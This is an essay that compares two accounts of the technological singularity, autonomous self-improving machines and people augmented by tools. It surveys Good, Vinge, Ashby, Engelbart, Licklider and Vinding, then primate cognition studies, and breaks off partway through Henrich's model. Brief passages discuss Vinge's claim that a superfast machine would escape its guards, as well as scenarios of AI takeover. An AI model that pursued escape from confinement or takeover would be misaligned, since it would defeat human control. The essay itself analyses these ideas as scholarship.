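# The Technological Singularity: Autonomous Machines or People with Tools

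## Two accounts of the singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which greater-than-human intelligence drives technical change faster than present models can predict. People who expect one disagree about where that intelligence would come from. In the autonomous account, the decisive abilities will belong to machines that improve themselves and no longer need human partners. In the other account, those abilities will belong to people together with their tools, knowledge and institutions, and artificial intelligence (AI) is the latest extension of that combination. This second account has no settled name, and "people-plus-tools view" is only a descriptive label. Both accounts are much older than present AI systems and, to a surprising degree, come from the same few texts.

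### Von Neumann and Good

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense is in *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary that Stanislaw Ulam wrote for other mathematicians after his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer go on living in the ways familiar to us.

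That one sentence is the whole record, and the wording is Ulam's. It follows von Neumann's worry that people might one day stop valuing abstract science. It doesn't mention thinking machines, although von Neumann was working on a theory of automata when he fell ill and Ulam describes that work a few pages later. Von Neumann had published his own thoughts on technology in *Can We Survive Technology?*, which appeared in Fortune in 1955 and described a problem of space and organisation. He argued that industry had grown safely for a century and a half because it could keep spreading over more territory, and that by the early twentieth century the territory was running out. The crisis he described comes from people using ever larger tools on a planet of fixed size. If the original singularity fits either account, it is closer to the one about people with tools.

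The self-improving machine comes from the statistician Irving John Good. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that a good enough machine could go to work designing an even better one. An "explosion" would then occur, machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. The version that everyone quotes came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument from there is short:

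1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any person, and could design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines would be better designers again, and so on round the loop.

He called this loop an intelligence explosion and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people will ever need to make, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Some quotations leave out this condition.

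The definition compares the machine with "any man", but thousands of engineers design a computer, using software, factories and a literature that earlier engineers left them. A machine might therefore outdo every individual alive and still be a worse designer than the industry that built it. Good (1962) had already given at least part of an answer, pointing out that machines could communicate so as to act as a single machine, while human committees have to rely on speech. If that is right, a group of such machines should outperform the committee as well as each of its members, but this is an extra claim that isn't part of the definition. The definition also doesn't specify the pace of improvement. Each machine could design a better one with a smaller gain each time, and the result would not be an explosion.

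Good thought such a machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century, which it did not. He was also more concerned with human beings than his later reputation suggests. The 1965 paper opens by stating that the survival of man depends on building the machine early. Good expected that its builders would first have to understand the human brain better, and that machines would build all the later ones.

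Later writers have pulled apart two things that Good's "explosion" runs together. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level and "speed explosion" for a rapid rise in computing resources. The case for a speed explosion, which he takes from Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky, is mostly arithmetic. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and suppose AI systems then take over the research that produces the doublings. After one doubling they get through two years' worth of work in a single calendar year, after the next in six months, then in three. The total time is

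$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years},$$

so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Hutter thinks physics will probably forbid the literal infinity, though he adds that computers could come nowhere near it and still change the world past recognition. The sum also assumes that thinking is the only thing that takes time in research. If an experiment or a chip factory keeps to its own schedule, the series stops shrinking.

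### Vinge's two roads

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction novelist, gave the singularity its present meaning in a talk to a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) noted that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, society would only have a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

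He saw four ways it might happen. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks might do so together with their users. The interface between a person and a computer might grow so intimate that one could reasonably call the user superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. In every case but the first, the superhuman entity includes people or is a person.

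Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification (IA), which uses technology to increase people's intellectual abilities. He contrasted it with AI, which aims to build a separate intelligence. He counted every improvement in how people access or share information as some increase over natural intelligence. He thought that even in 1993 a person with a doctorate and a good computer workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. The projects he wanted to see included chess tournaments open to teams of a person and a program, and local networks that would make a group of people more effective than its members, so that the group could be studied as a "combination organism". He thought the Internet was advancing the fastest of all the joint human and machine tools.

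Vinge also thought IA was very likely the much easier road to superhuman intelligence. He reasoned that the hardest development problems have already been solved in human beings, so building up from a working mind ought to be easier than finding out what a mind is and then constructing one. This is sensible engineering advice, but it applies better to screens and networks, which leave the brain as it is, than to devices inside the skull. Vinge conceded that adding a high-bandwidth connection to the pathways the brain already has would be far harder.

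The same essay also states the autonomous account bluntly. Vinge complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his own idea. He argued that the machine Good described would not be a "tool" of people, any more than people are tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He also did not think people could keep it locked up, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than its guards would find a way out over years of its own time. He called greater speed alone weak superhumanity, the milder case. He doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of the dog's own time. A strongly superhuman mind would surpass a human mind roughly as a human mind surpasses a dog's.

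Vinge's essay, usually cited for the autonomous account, also describes the other one and rates it the easier way to reach the singularity. Later summaries tend to keep only the autonomous account. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describe Good's machines that make themselves smarter and say that later authors called this the singularity, citing Vinge's essay as one of two references. Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), reports that the word now often means the intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines creates the next. That is a fair report of how the word is used, but as a summary of Vinge's essay it leaves out three of the four routes he describes.

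Amnon Eden spent some years collecting arguments about the singularity from its supporters and critics. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) tried to clear up the confusion by identifying three ingredients in every careful version: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, meaning an intellect so far beyond ours that the usual measures stop making sense. Ulam's sentence has only the first two. The list helps in checking what a speaker is claiming. In July 2026 Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, said that we are now in the singularity, but he also described one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, so his account includes acceleration but not discontinuity.

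Eden argued that the word "singularity" covers two quite different scenarios, despite the elements they share. In one, a singularity of artificial superintelligence, software minds overtake human beings. In the other, a singularity of posthuman superintelligence, human beings become the superior intellects by merging with their technology. He blamed this double meaning for much of the confusion in the debate, including newspapers and magazines mixing up the two scenarios. He also described the two as being in a race whose outcome is still open.

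The distinction is worth keeping, but Eden's judgments about the two scenarios are shakier. He calls the AI scenario often dystopian and the IA scenario usually utopian, and ends by treating AI as the greatest threat to humanity and IA as its greatest hope. Vinge had hoped to find that IA was safer, but could not. He wrote that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", because people carry millions of years of evolved rivalry, and that a creature built from scratch might well turn out kinder. Human involvement does not solve the political problem of who gets amplified and what they then do to everyone else.

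### Three questions

Even with Eden's distinction in hand, people on the two sides often talk past each other, because three separate questions are in play.

How much of a bridge designer's ability comes from her brain, and how much from her schooling, her software and the tables of material strengths that other people measured? The same question applies to an AI system, whose abilities might come from its architecture, the human writing it learned from, or the engineers who keep adjusting it.

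Comparing abilities also requires choosing a unit, which might be a machine, a person with a machine, or a whole society with its libraries and firms. This choice can decide the comparison before anyone has measured anything. In Vinge's example, the top marks come from a PhD holder and her workstation together. A program that beats a person with a pencil may lose to the same person with a search engine, or to a laboratory. The same difficulty arises in defining superintelligence. If the word covers any system that greatly exceeds individual humans in nearly all intellectual work, a collective could qualify, and a large research community arguably already exceeds its members by a wide margin.

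The last question is whether people stay necessary and whether they stay in charge. With Good's docile machine, people stay in charge but have nothing they need to do. *Three AI Futures* (2025), an opinion piece in the magazine Communications of the ACM, describes the opposite worry. Businesses and governments hand over one process after another to automated systems that cannot care about anybody, until people are subject to the systems. People could lose control in this way to software that lacks general human-level intelligence and falls far short of the machine Good described.

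An account of what causes the singularity does not settle what role people will eventually have, as Vinge's own views show. He thinks the easiest way to produce superhuman ability is to join people to computers and to each other. Yet after setting out the IA programme, he writes of "the passing of humankind from center stage". In the kindest future he can imagine, humans become their own successors, and those who stay unaltered can hope for benign treatment and perhaps for the appearance of being masters. A reader who counts the amplified successors as people may say that people kept their place, but the unaltered ones would still have lost theirs.

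Hutter offers a mechanism for this outcome. A biological brain has a bounded capacity, while the technology attached to it has a much higher bound or none. If the combination keeps improving, nearly all the improvement happens in the artificial part, which becomes more and more dominant until the brain is "eventually superfluous". On this view, technology does amplify people, but only temporarily. The inference also assumes that the artificial part can eventually supply whatever the brain was supplying. If it cannot, the brain is a bottleneck, the slowest input the combination still needs, and limits the combination to its own pace. Which of these happens is an empirical question about particular kinds of work, which reasoning about bounded and unbounded quantities cannot settle.

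### A family of positions

"People plus tools" covers positions that differ considerably. Some mainly concern what causes capability to grow and which unit that capability belongs to. Douglas Engelbart's programme for augmenting human intellect and the philosopher Magnus Vinding's argument that human power lies in tools and cooperation are both of this kind. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), J. C. R. Licklider proposed a division of labour in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers do the work that can be reduced to routine. The inventor Ray Kurzweil goes much further and expects people and machines to merge. James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas expect the next growth of intelligence to come from societies of people and AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction).

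A blog post in the magazine Discover argued for a "Cybernetic Singularity", a gradual blending of brain and computer with a human being always at the centre and no sudden take-off. It argued that people are better at imagination and computers at calculation, and offered chess as proof, since a player with a program was then supposed to be far superior to either alone. Good had divided the talents in almost the same way in 1965, assigning speed and accuracy to the machine and imagination to man, but he drew the opposite conclusion about the future. The two forecasts differ on whether this division is permanent.

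| Position | Holder | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Good | A machine that outdoes every person at design produces better and better successors. People need invent nothing more, and keep control only if the machine is docile. |
| Two roads to the superhuman | Vinge | Superhuman intelligence arrives through AI or, more easily, through IA. Unaltered people leave centre stage either way. |
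| Temporary amplification | Hutter | Brain and computer improve together for a while, until the artificial part does everything. |
| Symbiosis | Licklider, in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* | People choose goals and judge results, and computers do the routine work in close partnership with them. |
| Merger | Kurzweil, as Communications of the ACM describes him | Humans and machines merge completely into a new, superhuman species. |
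| Cybernetic singularity | Discover | Brains and computers blend gradually, with no runaway and with a human being at the centre. |
| Automation singularity | Communications of the ACM | Unless present practices change, people drift into subjection to automated systems, with no superintelligence required. |

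## How people and tools produce abilities together

The people-plus-tools view began as engineering. Between 1956 and 1962, three researchers each asked how people of ordinary ability could solve problems too hard for any one of them, and each described a system with a person as one of its parts. In the earliest of these designs, the person does very little.

### Ashby's amplifier

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) began with the limits of the human mind. Psychologists had found very few adults with an IQ over 150 and none over 200, so searching for a cleverer leader would not help much with a problem like managing an economy. Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), compared that search to the Romans breeding stronger slaves. Physical power increased greatly only when people turned from muscles to engines. A workman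 whose body produces about a tenth of a horsepower can now use a thousand, and Ashby wrote that an "intelligence-amplifier" of the same ratio would give a person an IQ of a million. The figure is rhetorical, because IQ scores rank people against each other and cannot be meaningfully multiplied.

Ashby proposed to amplify selection, since candidate answers are easy to produce. He coded a short equation as 73 binary digits and considered the molecules colliding in a cubic centimetre of air. If each turn to the left or right counts as a digit, he calculated, the molecules produce the equation correctly more than a hundred thousand times a second. A doodling child might also write it down, but he is no mathematician, because he would just as happily write a false one. As he learns mathematics, he becomes less productive and more selective. On this account, solving a problem means picking an acceptable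 answer from a set of possible ones, and the degree of selection depends on the size of the set.

Critics had an old objection to this kind of project. A machine selects only what its designer made it select, so it can do no more than he can. Ashby replied with the case of a stoker who shovels coal into a furnace and so keeps every wheel in a factory turning. Energy is constant during the lifting and again during the burning, but the two stages involve different amounts of it, and the small amount sets off the large one. Selection comes apart in the same way. Ashby imagined hesitating between two plumbers, Brown and Green, and settling on Green. That choice, one out of two, is worth 1 bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 others, a selection of

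$$\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6 \text{ bits}.$$

Both have selected the same plumber, and a 1-bit choice has determined a 15.6-bit one. (It also helps that somebody had compiled a telephone directory.)

The machine consists of two coupled systems. One is the system with the problem, such as an economy. The designer builds the other so that it can come to rest only when a stated condition holds, for instance fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and more than £500 a year for every family. Until then, it keeps forcing random changes on the economy. If both settle, the condition holds, even though the designer didn't foresee the arrangement that satisfied it. Ashby's Homeostat did this on a small scale, with four boxes of components that drew on about 300,000 random combinations until four needles stayed at their central positions.

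Ashby knew that blind trial can take far too long. A thousand components with a hundred possible settings each give $100^{1000}$ combinations. If the machine can find the right setting of each component separately, it needs only $100 \times 1000 = 100{,}000$ trials, which take a little over a day at one per second. Ashby thought social and economic problems probably break into parts often enough for this to help, though he admitted that nobody had explored the question adequately. Another way to shorten the search is to test possibilities on a model, as Leverrier and Adams did when they found Neptune with pencil, paper and mathematics. A third is to start from what earlier work has ruled out, so much of an intelligence amplifier's intelligence comes from people who died long before anyone posed the problem.

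Krippendorff notes in his summary of the design on the Principia Cybernetica website that people supply the intelligence to be amplified when they choose a criterion and build the machine. Ashby wrote that the selecting part then works "without further reference to the designer" and can outdo him. His design is a founding document for the view that keeps people in the system, but it fits that view poorly, because people start the machine and then leave it alone, much as in the autonomous account. They remain essential only for choosing the criterion. That choice involves more than setting Ashby's three numbers, since a government could bring unemployment and violent crime below his limits by locking up the unemployed.

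### Engelbart's trained human being

Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force's research office, kept the person at work from start to finish. He wanted to make people better at understanding complex situations and solving the problems in them, and he began by asking how they manage it already. Someone with the usual senses, brain and muscles, but from a society without cars or libraries, cannot drive through traffic or request a book. Engelbart put the difference down to four "augmentation means":

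- artefacts, the physical objects with which people handle things and symbols;
- language, the concepts into which a person divides the world, together with their symbols;
- methodology, the procedures and strategies a person follows in solving a problem;
- training, which makes the person skilled enough to use the other means.

The unit that has abilities is then a Human using Language, Artefacts and Methodology in which he is Trained, or H-LAM/T for short.

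Engelbart pictured the abilities of such a system as a hierarchy. Muscle movements make up a pencil stroke, strokes make up letters, and writing serves larger processes such as organising a committee. Some processes happen wholly inside the person, some wholly inside an artefact, and others combine the two. In one of his examples, a person writing a memo has to plan it, develop the subject matter, compose the text, produce a copy and distribute it. The writer can plan and compose a one-paragraph memo in their head, but a difficult memo needs at least pencil and paper throughout, because the writer revises the plan and goes through several drafts. Deciding which step comes when is a further ability, which Engelbart called the executive capability. He thought it draws on habit, rules of thumb, prejudice and intuition as well as on learned method.

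He then imagined changing one tool. The writer now has an electric typewriter with a hand-held stylus that can read its printed characters, so sweeping the stylus over a line of an old draft makes the machine type that line again. This was imaginary in 1962, but copy and paste now does roughly the same thing. The writer can put down first thoughts in any order and rearrange them later. She can follow more complicated trains of thought without losing them. It becomes worth her while to keep special files that feed into current work, and these make still more complicated procedures possible. So a change low in the hierarchy alters abilities well above it, and most of its effect would not show up in a measurement of typing speed. The changes higher up may in turn make idle low-level abilities useful.

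Engelbart also tested the effect of a worse tool, this time in an actual experiment. He and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick and wrote with it. They wrote more slowly and less precisely, and had to write larger to hurry. Copying the passage out twice tired the hand and arm. Engelbart wondered what would have become of commerce, government and long written arguments if this had been the best pencil available. The experiment confirms only the undisputed point that a worse tool makes a person worse at writing, and the wider effect on civilisation is a plausible guess.

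In the report, Engelbart also considered where the intelligence in such a system is located. He imagined breaking a computer down from its program through machine commands and logic circuits to transistors, and found no intelligent component at any level. He concluded that intelligence comes from organisation, in a person's nerve cells as much as in a machine. The term "intelligence amplifier", which his project credited to Ashby, had been a joke around the project. Engelbart resisted it at first because he did not plan to make anyone's brain cleverer, but he accepted it once he saw the amplified intelligence as belonging to the whole H-LAM/T system rather than to the human within it.

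That conclusion fits a little awkwardly with the H in the name, which stands for "human". If intelligence comes from organisation, a system without a human could in principle be organised equally well. Engelbart assumed that the person makes the key decision that solves a problem, and that everything the system does beforehand prepares the person's mind for it. This is a sensible aim for a project meant to help people understand things, but it is not a finding about what every capable system needs. His framework includes processes that artefacts carry out without human intervention, and he gave no reason why these could not come to make up nearly all of a task.

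### Licklider's clerical hours

Licklider had already tried to measure how much of technical thinking a machine might take over. According to *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, he could find no time-and-motion study of scientists' mental work, so he kept a record of his own work in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours on calculations to make the data comparable, then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he often chose what to work on by whether he could manage the clerical work.

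Suppose a computer did the clerical work instantly and the rest took Licklider as long as before. He would get through his thinking

$$\frac{1}{0.15} \approx 6.7$$

times as fast, and no further improvement in the computer would speed him up, because his own 15 per cent would be the bottleneck. Licklider did not do this sum, and his figure won't bear much weight. He studied one person, himself, and admitted that the sample was inadequate. The sum also leaves out the gain Engelbart cared about most, since a researcher free of the plotting and calculating would take on different problems. Still, it shows why a partnership of this kind may be unstable. The better the machine gets at its share, the more anyone in a hurry stands to gain by handing it some of the person's share too.

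Licklider wrote that symbiosis is "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and conceded that in the distant future machines would do the thinking alone. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance by themselves before 1980. He calculated that this left five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. He put a time limit even on his division of labour, in which people supply the goals and motivations "at least in the early years". In *Licklider 1960*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2023) reads him as saying that augmentation may be a passing stage on the way to full automation, but one long enough to be worth thinking through.

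Licklider also described some large control systems of his day in which the operators mainly did the jobs that engineers had found infeasible to automate. He suggested calling these systems "humanly extended machines" and did not count them as symbiosis. So we can't conclude that tools are extending people's abilities just because people are part of the system, since they may be there to fill gaps in the automation.

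### Vinding's tools

Engelbart and Licklider were describing systems they hoped somebody would build. Magnus Vinding thinks that human ability has always worked this way. Vinding, in *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”*, takes issue with the remark that intelligence is the only advantage people have over lions. A competent head without arms or legs would not escape a lion, he points out, and could only regret the tools it lacked. His argument goes roughly like this:

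1. Intelligence, in the sense that matters for power over the world, is the ability to achieve goals.
2. Achieving goals takes tools in a very broad sense, which may be cognitive, anatomical, physical, cultural or societal.
3. The human brain is one part of this collection. People need it for virtually everything they do, and it is almost never enough.
4. So no individual mind has much of this ability alone, and a machine's mind would be no exception.

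Vinding treats the mind as a collection of tools. In his account, RNA built DNA and DNA helped to build brain structures. He finds no "special intelligence thing" at any level, only "tools all the way down". In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) applies the same idea to why people outdo chimpanzees and remarks that the human brain accomplishes little on its own.

A person doing long division with a pencil uses five kinds of tools. The cognitive tools include the memory that holds a remainder and the attention that keeps the place. Eyes and a hand that can steer the pencil are anatomical tools. The pencil and paper are physical tools. The numerals and the division procedure are cultural tools, which hardly anyone who uses them could have invented. The societal tools include the school that taught the procedure and the trade that brings graphite and wood to the same factory. If any one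 of the five kinds is missing, the division goes much worse or doesn't happen at all. Levinson (2023) similarly describes culture as a multitude of tools. Some, such as hammers and levers, amplify the body, while "cognitive artifacts" such as the abacus extend mental powers.

When the same person uses a laptop, all five kinds of tool are still involved, but the laptop stores the remainders and follows the procedure. The person needs only enough arithmetic to know which numbers to divide. The physical and societal tools now include chip factories and a power grid. The whole system can do far more than before, while the person does less of the cognitive work. This fits Vinding's theory, because he counts the abilities of software among the cognitive tools, but it also suggests that the theory does not guarantee people a role.

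Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed a related idea in 1998, the extended mind, which holds that objects outside the brain can be essential parts of cognitive processes. Korth (2025) describes this relation as constitutive, symmetrical and causal. Most of the controversy is about "constitutive", which means that the marks on paper in long division can be part of the thinking, just as a remembered digit is, and not only an aid to it. Vinding doesn't need this claim because he is concerned with what an ability depends on, and a pencil factory contributes to the division without being part of anybody's mind. The extended mind wouldn't guarantee people a role either, because if it makes no difference whether a part of the process is inside the skull, it is hard to see why any part has to be.

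*The Intelligence Explosion Revisited*, a paper in the journal Foresight, separates two things that Vinding's definition combines. It uses "intelligence" for an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne" for the more general ability to solve problems, technology included. The person with the laptop may be no more intelligent than her great-grandmother, but she has far more techne. This vocabulary seems better than Vinding's. It lets us restate his claim as saying that techne depends on a great deal besides intelligence, and Good's as saying that a large enough rise in machine intelligence would increase machine techne. Both claims could be true, which would leave the disagreement over how much and how fast machine techne would rise.

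### Does the view win by definition?

If intelligence means everything that goes into achieving goals, nobody has much of it alone. A critic can grant this and restate the worry using a narrower definition. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which Matuschak records in his notes in *Rich Sutton*. This differs from Vinding's definition only in the words "the computational part". By McCarthy's definition, a machine isolated from the world could be very intelligent, but that wouldn't show how well it would do in the world.

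Replacing "intelligence" with "skill at designing machines" in Good's argument doesn't weaken the loop, since a machine with more of this skill than its designers could still design a better one. The redefinition does, however, expose a common mistake. People use "intelligence" both for outdoing everyone at cognitive tasks and for getting one's way in the world, and they move from the first to the second without accounting for the materials, energy and cooperation required. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding argues that even a million times as many agents writing software would soon run into limits on hardware production and energy. He has identified a missing premise that anyone who predicts an explosion should supply, though he hasn't shown that it is false.

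Scott Alexander defends the ordinary concept of intelligence in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), a reply to a remark on Twitter. He argues that a concept is just a bundle of useful correlations. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he would beat her at tasks such as lifting, wrestling and gripping. This doesn't require an essence of strength, and the concept is useful even though it can't settle whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger. Alexander says intellectual abilities correlate about as strongly as physical ones. He gives a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, and one of 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands. He adds that GPT-4 beat GPT-3 and GPT-2 on both parts of the SAT.

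This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the word "intelligence" refers to nothing. Aeon's *Why intelligence exists only in the eye of the beholder* calls intelligence a label on "a jumble of independent traits", but a correlation of 0.72 is hard to reconcile with independence. It is a weaker answer to Vinding, who accepts that IQ is very informative but compares a single measure of intelligence to a country's GDP, which predicts a great deal although countless things go into it. The correlations also come from people and from successive models of one family, and they might not hold when people are compared with models. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI systems to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. Such a system would be hard to rank above or below a person, just as Tyson is hard to rank against Schwarzenegger.

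Alexander argues that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea. In the same way, anyone strong enough to open a box of steroids with a very tight lid can become stronger still. He adds that coherence doesn't show an explosion will happen, but he thinks explosions of this kind have happened before. One of his two examples is writing, which let people leave "training data" for each other and made them smarter "in a practical sense", whether or not their IQs rose. Engelbart would have called this a gain in language and artefacts. In the other example, iodine supplements changed the brains themselves and raised IQ by a few points.

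Vinding's replies to his critics are uneven. One critic thought he believed that inborn differences in intelligence hardly matter. He replies that they clearly matter in many contexts, but that many other traits, including good looks, also help people get ahead. Another objection is that von Neumann achieved far more than an average brain could. Vinding answers that von Neumann, who reportedly wanted to bomb the enemy today rather than tomorrow, would have been a poor choice to lead a bid for world domination. That is a fair point about skills being specific, but one remark is weak evidence of anyone's political ability. Vinding also asks why nobody fears that GDP will suddenly explode once it reaches a certain level. In *When Machines Improve Machines* he grants that the world economy's growth rate has risen rapidly in the past and that some people expect it to do so again, so the comparison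 is less reassuring than he suggests.

His most interesting claim is that world GDP is a far better measure of a randomly chosen person's ability to achieve goals than that person's IQ. He is surely right if we compare someone alive today with someone from the year 1000. But world GDP can't explain why one of two people who grew up in the same town is more capable than the other, because they share the same economy. A contest between AI systems and people in the same year looks more like this second comparison. To the extent that both sides can use the same libraries, factories and markets, the outcome depends on what they do not share, and cognitive ability could be a large part of that.

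One critic argues that tools increase the reward for being more intelligent than the competition, so a quick AI takeover becomes more likely as technology advances. Vinding gives three reasons for doubt. In an advanced society, the AI system's rivals are more capable too, it has more technology to master, and people may know more about the risks and how to counter them. These are decent reasons to think that one machine would struggle to overtake everyone else quickly, but the first also applies if the rivals are other machines. Vinding's argument doesn't rule out a society of machines with bodies, factories, a culture and institutions of its own, which would have plenty of ability in his sense.

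The fact that every capable system so far has had people in it shows only that nobody has had a substitute yet. Horses, which Levinson lists among the tools that amplify the body, were part of nearly every fast way of travelling overland until engines replaced them. To show that people must stay, one would have to name a job in the system and explain why a machine can't do it. Among the engineers, Ashby suggested choosing the criterion, and Engelbart suggested making the key decision. Licklider thought people would be needed for very unlikely situations and for gaps the program does not cover. The last two are claims about what machines can do, and anyone can check them against the machines of the day.

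Choosing the criterion is a different kind of job, partly because it isn't clear what it takes to have a goal. In the essay that Matuschak summarises, the AI researcher Richard Sutton asks whether a thermostat is trying to achieve anything. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he suggests that a system has a goal when treating it as having one helps us understand its behaviour. By that standard, an AI system could have goals as much as a person does. People would then keep choosing the criterion only as long as they could insist on it.

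## Why humans came to outdo chimpanzees

How much forest chimpanzees keep depends mostly on human decisions, although the two lineages split only about six million years ago and a human brain is only about three times the size of an ape's. People on both sides of the dispute cite this precedent because nothing else in the history of life looks as much like one kind of mind surpassing the others, but they disagree about what caused it.

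In the autonomous account, humans came to outdo chimpanzees because they had better brains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* (2014) by arguing that a modest advantage in general intelligence gave people language, technology and complex societies, so that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. If machines surpassed people in general intelligence, the fate of people would depend on the machines in the same way. According to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky made the comparison with chimpanzees in 2017 when he answered François Chollet, an AI researcher sceptical about the intelligence explosion. Some versions of the argument place animals and people on a scale of intelligence, with rats at 30, chimpanzees at 60, the village idiot at 90 and Einstein at 100, and suggest that a machine might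 score many hundreds.

The person who started the LessWrong discussion found the analogy compelling but noted that it rests on one case. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, yet leopards still kill them, and cleverer animals don't generally dominate their habitats. The human case therefore looks more like the crossing of some threshold than an example of the smarter animal winning. Whether there is another threshold above us is an open question.

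Vinding thinks the threshold was symbolic language and technology that each generation inherits and improves, neither of which chimpanzees have. He calls each a step from zero to one, which nobody can take again. Biologists can refine the theory of evolution, for example, but they can't again go from having no idea where species come from to having a good one. He adds that most of the gap between chimpanzees and modern humans opened after early humans appeared. Early humans presumably could have learned calculus, but nobody could teach them. An explanation based on individual brains therefore leaves out most of what happened, and he thinks people who rely on it are misled into expecting a sudden takeover by one machine with a better brain.

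He also concludes that future machines will not baffle us as much as we baffle chimpanzees. He relies on the economist Robin Hanson, who says that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they understand nothing abstractly, and on the writer Ramez Naam, who points out that he can already calculate limits on a computer built around a star. This seems right about understanding, but it offers little reassurance about power, because Naam's calculation would do little to help anyone compete with such a computer.

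The "zero to one" argument has another weakness. Vinding counts the whole rise from harvesting no energy to using hundreds of quintillions of joules a year as part of the step, and calls any further increase merely quantitative. But quantitative differences in energy and technology have been enough for some human societies to overrun others. A machine could therefore get far ahead even if nobody can repeat the step.

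### Children and apes on the same tests

If the human advantage lies in learning from others, small children should be much better than apes at social tasks but not much better at other tasks. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this prediction against the rival hypothesis that humans are more intelligent in general. They gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year and could not read. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks, spread over several days.

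| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a hidden reward by its noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |
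| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for living in cultural groups and that children use them to acquire their other skills. The totals fit this very well, but the social total depends heavily on one task. It averages three scales, one of which consists only of the demonstration task, with three trials per participant. Without that scale, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to about 20. The remaining lead is still substantial, and Vinding's reading requires a large gap in copying like this one. The children also did better than both ape species on three of the four tasks about causes, so the researchers allowed that the human speciality might be a grasp of hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

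The tie on physical tasks is harder to interpret. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons given the same battery had results largely comparable to those of the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar outcome for ravens. Physical intelligence may vary little among these animals, or the battery may be too coarse to show the differences. If it is too coarse, the tie between children and chimpanzees is weak evidence that they are equal.

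The difference in age also matters. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children's brains had years of growth ahead. Herrmann's team sensibly chose toddlers so as to test children before schooling, but the tests would miss general abilities that mature later. Settling the question would require a group of people to grow up without any culture, which would be unethical.

Social skill alone is evidently not enough either. Herrmann and colleagues mention that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, yet dogs have not accumulated any technology.

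### How a population gains or loses a skill

The people-plus-tools view needs an account of how culture accumulates, and the best-known one is a small mathematical model. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, imagined a population in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, say the best net-maker. Most copies are worse than the original. A few turn out better, through luck or experiment, and the best of those becomes the example for the next generation. Average skill then changes by

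$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta(\varepsilon + \ln N).$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $\bar z$ is the population's average skill, and $\Delta \bar z$ is its change from one generation to the next.
- $\alpha$ is how far the most common result of copying falls below the expert's own skill. It is large for things that are hard to learn.
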